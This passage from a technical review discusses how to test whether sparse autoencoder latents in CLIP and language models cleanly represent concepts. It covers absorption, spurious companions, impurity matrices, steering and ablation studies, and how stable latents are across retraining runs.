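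3. For each test token that the classifier gets right, they calculate each latent's contribution along p, which is its activation times the dot product of its decoder direction with p.
4. If the main latents contribute less than the model's full activation does, they add up the positive contributions of the other latents.

The score for a token is

absorption = A / (A + M),

where M is the total contribution of the main latents and A is that of the others. If the main latents contribute 1 for "snake" and a snake latent contributes 3, the absorption is 0.75. The SAE's score is the average over all the tokens that the classifier gets right, with 0 for those that show no absorption.

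With the published settings, any positive contribution counts towards A, however small, so some of the measured absorption could be stray overlap between directions. Stray overlap should increase when more latents are active at once, but Karvonen and colleagues found less absorption in that case.

They also found that absorption got worse as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. Over the same range, written descriptions generally became better at predicting when latents would fire. Latents in a wider dictionary can therefore be easier to describe but have more exceptions, and purity would reflect only the improvement.

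The benchmark covers only first-letter labels. For other labels, the analyst can list the items a latent misses and check which other latents fire on them. If a dog latent misses every pug and a pug latent fires on all of them, absorption is the likely explanation.

### Backgrounds, captions and other companions

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 horse photos in a dataset have a photographer's caption in the corner, and no other photos do. A latent that responds only to the caption and a latent that responds to horses both have a purity of 1 at every cut-off up to 200. Their label counts are identical at these cut-offs, so no formula based on those counts can tell them apart. Testing both latents on photos of cars with the caption pasted on and horses with it cropped out can distinguish them.

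In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) searched CLIP for misleading associations. They trained SAEs with 30,000 latents on CLIP's final image vectors and estimated how much each latent contributed to the match between an image and a class name. For each ImageNet class, they recorded how much each latent usually contributed on photos of that class. They then took photos of other things that CLIP matched strongly with the class name, and flagged any latent whose contribution was more than three standard deviations above its usual level.

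The flagged latents that were checked by hand included 76 cases that involved words with two meanings, such as "crane", and 78 that involved compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat". Another 21 came from text in the picture and 57 from spurious visual correlations. These counts don't show how common the problem is, because the search was designed to find extreme cases.

A latent can look pure for a category when it detects a feature that is only correlated with that category. Dreyer and colleagues trained a linear classifier on image vectors from a medical version of CLIP to distinguish melanomas from other skin lesions. One of the most influential latents for "not melanoma" responded to a red hue. If nearly all the reddest images in a dataset showed other lesions, this latent would look pure for "not melanoma". Making the images redder lowered the classifier's accuracy on melanomas from 80.5%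 to 59.9% and raised its accuracy on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%. Retraining the classifier with random shifts along the red direction reduced the fall in melanoma accuracy from 20.6 percentage points to 5.1.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*, instead use a dimension's whole range of values. They assume that each dimension has an intended concept. For every dimension i and concept j, they train a small neural network to predict concept j from dimension i alone, and they record the AUROC of its predictions in row i and column j of a purity matrix. The diagonal entries measure how well the dimensions predict their intended concepts, and the other entries measure how well they predict the other concepts.

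A high value off the diagonal is not always a fault. If wings and beaks usually occur together, even a perfect wing detector will predict beaks. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore build a second matrix from the true labels and measure how far apart the two are:

impurity = (2/k) √(Σᵢⱼ (πᵢⱼ − π*ᵢⱼ)²),

where k is the number of concepts, π is the matrix for the learned dimensions and π* is the one for the true labels. With two independent concepts, π* has 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. If both dimensions predict both concepts perfectly, every entry of π is 1 and the impurity is 0.71.

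One test of the impurity score used artificial data with five on-off concepts. In the clean version, a dimension has a random value between 0.95 and 1 when its concept is present, and between 0 and 0.05 when it is absent. The contaminated version splits each of these ranges into 16 narrow bands and uses the choice of band to encode the other four concepts. A top set of all items above 0.95 would be perfectly pure in both versions. The impurity score was 0.05 for the clean version and 0.23 for the contaminated one, whereas four established measures differed by less than half a percentage point between the two versions.

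The impurity score should have been even higher. Each contaminated dimension contains enough information to identify all five concepts, and perfect prediction would have produced a score of about 0.75, given how strongly the concepts were correlated. The small networks apparently missed much of the information in bands only 0.003 wide. A low impurity score is therefore good evidence of a clean dimension only if the predictor is strong enough to detect any other concepts encoded in it.

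Hidden information matters when someone edits a concept. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared two models of fairly similar accuracy that first predict concepts and then use them to choose a class. Replacing randomly chosen concept predictions with the correct values improved the model with low impurity but worsened the one with high impurity, probably because each edit also disturbed what the dimension encoded about other concepts.

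An analyst could run the same test on an SAE latent by predicting captions, backgrounds and colours from its activation, but the test can find only companions that someone has labelled. Editing the input, as in Gupta and Kumar's patch swaps, is more direct and the better test when the analyst already suspects a particular companion.

### Concepts that cut across the labels

Low purity with object labels is weak evidence that a latent is semantically impure, because the latent may respond to redness or roundness. The table shows the top 40 photos for two invented latents, scored with ten object labels and again with ten colour labels.

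| Latent | Objects | Colours | Object purity | Colour purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 fire engines, 10 strawberries, 9 ladybirds, 7 postboxes | 38 red, 2 orange | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| B | 40 cars | 16 white, 12 black, 8 red, 4 blue | 1.00 | 0.44 |

An analyst with only the object labels would keep B and might discard A, and one with only the colour labels would do the reverse.

Dreyer and colleagues found real latents like A by comparing each latent's strongest images with the class names in ImageNet-21k, a much larger version of ImageNet. Some latents with strong activations matched none of the names well, but their images had themes such as clip art, video-game renderings and maps of US states. Counting object labels would not reveal these themes.

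A low purity score can still reflect a latent that has no coherent meaning. Of the 17,455 latents that Dreyer and colleagues analysed in one CLIP model, most had unexpectedly low clarity, so their top images did not look much alike. Low purity and low clarity together are a better reason to doubt a latent than low purity alone.

To support the claim that A represents redness, the analyst should choose the colour labels before scoring new photos. Fire engines, strawberries, ladybirds and postboxes are nearly always red, so the photos should also include red cars and unripe strawberries. Recolouring a photo without changing its shapes is an even better test. If A responds to redness, its activation should fall when a red fire engine is recoloured green.

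### Whether the model uses the dimension

A neuron's purity does not establish whether the neuron affects the model's behavior. If every weight that carries its output to the next layer were set to zero, its activations, top set and purity would stay the same, but it could no longer affect anything the model does. SAE latents raise a further problem, because the SAE is a separate network and the original model runs without it.

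A strong activation also doesn't prove that the model uses the latent. Dreyer and colleagues set latents in CLIP to zero, starting with the most active, and tracked how well each image matched its class name. In the two largest models, the first deletions gave odd results. They took this as a sign that some very active latents contribute nothing to the match or work against it.

Setting a dimension to zero, known as ablation, tests whether the output depends on it. Steering tests whether increasing it pushes the output towards the concept. For an SAE latent, the usual method is to add its decoder direction to the model's activation:

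x_steered = x + αmv,

where v is the direction, m is a typical scale for the latent, such as its maximum activation, and α sets the strength.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested whether SAEs with more interpretable latents are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs, covering three language models, five SAE types and six sparsity levels. They scored interpretability by how accurately a latent's written description predicted where it would fire. A language model gave the steered output three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so fluent text that ignores the concept scores zero.

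Across all 90 SAEs, Kendall's τ between the rankings by interpretability and by steering performance was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.42. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, here with a correction for ties. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

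Wang and colleagues then selected the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next token when amplified. This more than doubled the average steering score in each language model, but τ fell to 0.082, which is not significantly different from zero.

| SAEs compared | τ, before selection | τ, after selection |
|---|---|---|
| All 90 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| About 50 active latents | 0.54 | 0.25 |
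| About 80 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| About 160 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| About 320 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| About 520 | −0.22 | −0.18 |
| About 820 | −0.05 | 0.01 |

Each sparsity level has only 15 SAEs, so the estimates in these rows are imprecise, and only the 0.54 is statistically significant. Before selection, the average τ within sparsity levels was 0.17, with an interval that includes zero. Some of the overall association may therefore come from sparsity, which can affect both interpretability and steering.

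The fall after selection is weaker evidence against interpretability than it looks, because Wang and colleagues recalculated the steering score for the selected latents but kept the interpretability score for the whole SAE. The comparison doesn't show whether the more interpretable latents within an SAE are better or worse for steering. Their interpretability score also isn't label entropy, though there is no obvious reason to expect entropy to predict steering better.

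Ablation results can also be misleading. Delisle and Tan (2026) ranked latents by how much the model's predictions worsened when they removed each one (*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*). In five language models, between 43 and 48 of the top 50 latents had no match in an SAE trained from a different random start, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

They traced this to a few extremely large activations, which make the model's activations vary mostly along a single direction. Several latents can jointly reconstruct that direction. For example, one latent might contribute 5 units along it and 3 units sideways, and another 5 along it and −3 sideways. Together they give 10 units along it and none sideways. Removing the first leaves a sideways error of −3 that was never in the original activation. In four models, removing only the sideways part of a latent's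 contribution did 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole latent. Much of the damage may therefore reflect how the SAE divides up the activation rather than what the model uses.

To fix this, Delisle and Tan subtract the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 latents with a match from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Two Gemma models with a weaker dominant direction had match rates of 87% and 92% without this correction.

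To support the claim that a model uses a dimension for one concept, an intervention on that dimension should change how the model handles that concept but not related ones. SAEBench includes a test of this kind, RAVEL, which replaces some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still completes "People in Paris speak" with "French". Intervening on randomly chosen latents that fire equally often would show how much of the effect is not specific to the chosen latents.

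### Whether the dimension survives retraining

An SAE's latents depend partly on the random numbers that set its initial weights. If a latent disappears after retraining the SAE with different random numbers, it is hard to argue that the latent is a basic unit of the model, even if its purity is 1.

*Beyond SAEs* trained six types of SAE and its own method, ConSDL, three times each for two image models and two language models. ConSDL replaces the SAE's encoder with a search for the best activations for each input, which makes it slower to train. The paper paired latents from different runs by the cosine similarity of their directions. For CLIP, about 4,000 of the 12,288 latents in a standard ReLU SAE had an average similarity above 0.7 to their partners in the other runs, compared with about 9,000 in ConSDL. Some latents in TopK, another type of SAE, had partners that responded to completely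 unrelated images.

The paper supports using recurrence as a test with evidence from artificial data, where the true directions are known. Across methods and datasets, agreement between runs correlated at 0.90 with how well the dictionary recovered those directions. This result is about whole dictionaries, so it doesn't guarantee that any one recurring latent is real. Agreement can also be high because a dictionary contains duplicated latents. On CLIP, a version of ConSDL without its penalty on similar latents had higher agreement between runs than the full version (0.85 compared with 0.78), but it had 5,564 duplicated latents, while the full version had one.

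In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, varying only the random initialization. For each latent in a reference SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a match. The average was about 75% of the SAEs, but relatively few latents were near it. Many recurred in almost every run, and a smaller group recurred in almost none.

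Low token entropy did not distinguish stable latents from unstable ones. Both groups included latents with low and high entropy, and the unstable ones tended to respond to a narrower range of tokens. Many unstable latents fired on punctuation or word fragments, which would make them look pure if tokens were used as labels. Stable latents more often represented phrases or broader meanings that many words can express.

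Gerasimov and colleagues also found that removing stable latents harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. They chose that ratio because unstable latents fire less often. Delisle and Tan found a weak positive correlation (0.11 to 0.19) between importance and recurrence over all latents, but the latents at the extreme top of their ranking, whose removal did the most damage, rarely recurred. Random samples like those of Gerasimov and colleagues would include few of these extreme cases, which would explain the apparent conflict between the two studies.

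An unstable latent is not necessarily noise. The unstable latents from different runs had different directions but covered much the same region of activation space. Each run may produce different axes for that region, in which case a label attached to one axis is not reproducible even though the region is.

The latents an SAE learns also depend on the amount of training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. For one type of SAE on the language model Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents with a close match in the reference rose from 2% to 17% to 29%. Reconstruction with the smaller training sets was already close to the reference, so it gave little indication that most of the latents would change with more data.

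These figures may even overstate how often latents recur. In two of the three pairs of matched latents that Ghosh and colleagues describe, both latents have the same number in their SAEs. With thousands of latents, that would be very unlikely unless the SAEs shared a random start. SAEs with different random starts would probably agree less.

The definition of a match also affects the result. Ghosh and colleagues paired latents once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and 67% of the latents in the 5-million-token SAE had the same partner both times. Only 2% also had a cosine similarity above 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder. One moderately similar pair matched a latent for medical topics such as cancer with one for mathematical expressions and code. Even a threshold of 0.7 is not very strict, since it allows an angle of about 45 degrees.

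A direct check on a latent with high purity is to retrain the SAE several times, find the closest matching latent in each run, and count the labels in that latent's top set on the same photos. If "dog" remains the dominant label in nearly every run, the result does not depend on one random start. It could still depend on dictionary size, as it did for the golden retriever latent, so at least one of the new runs should use a different size.
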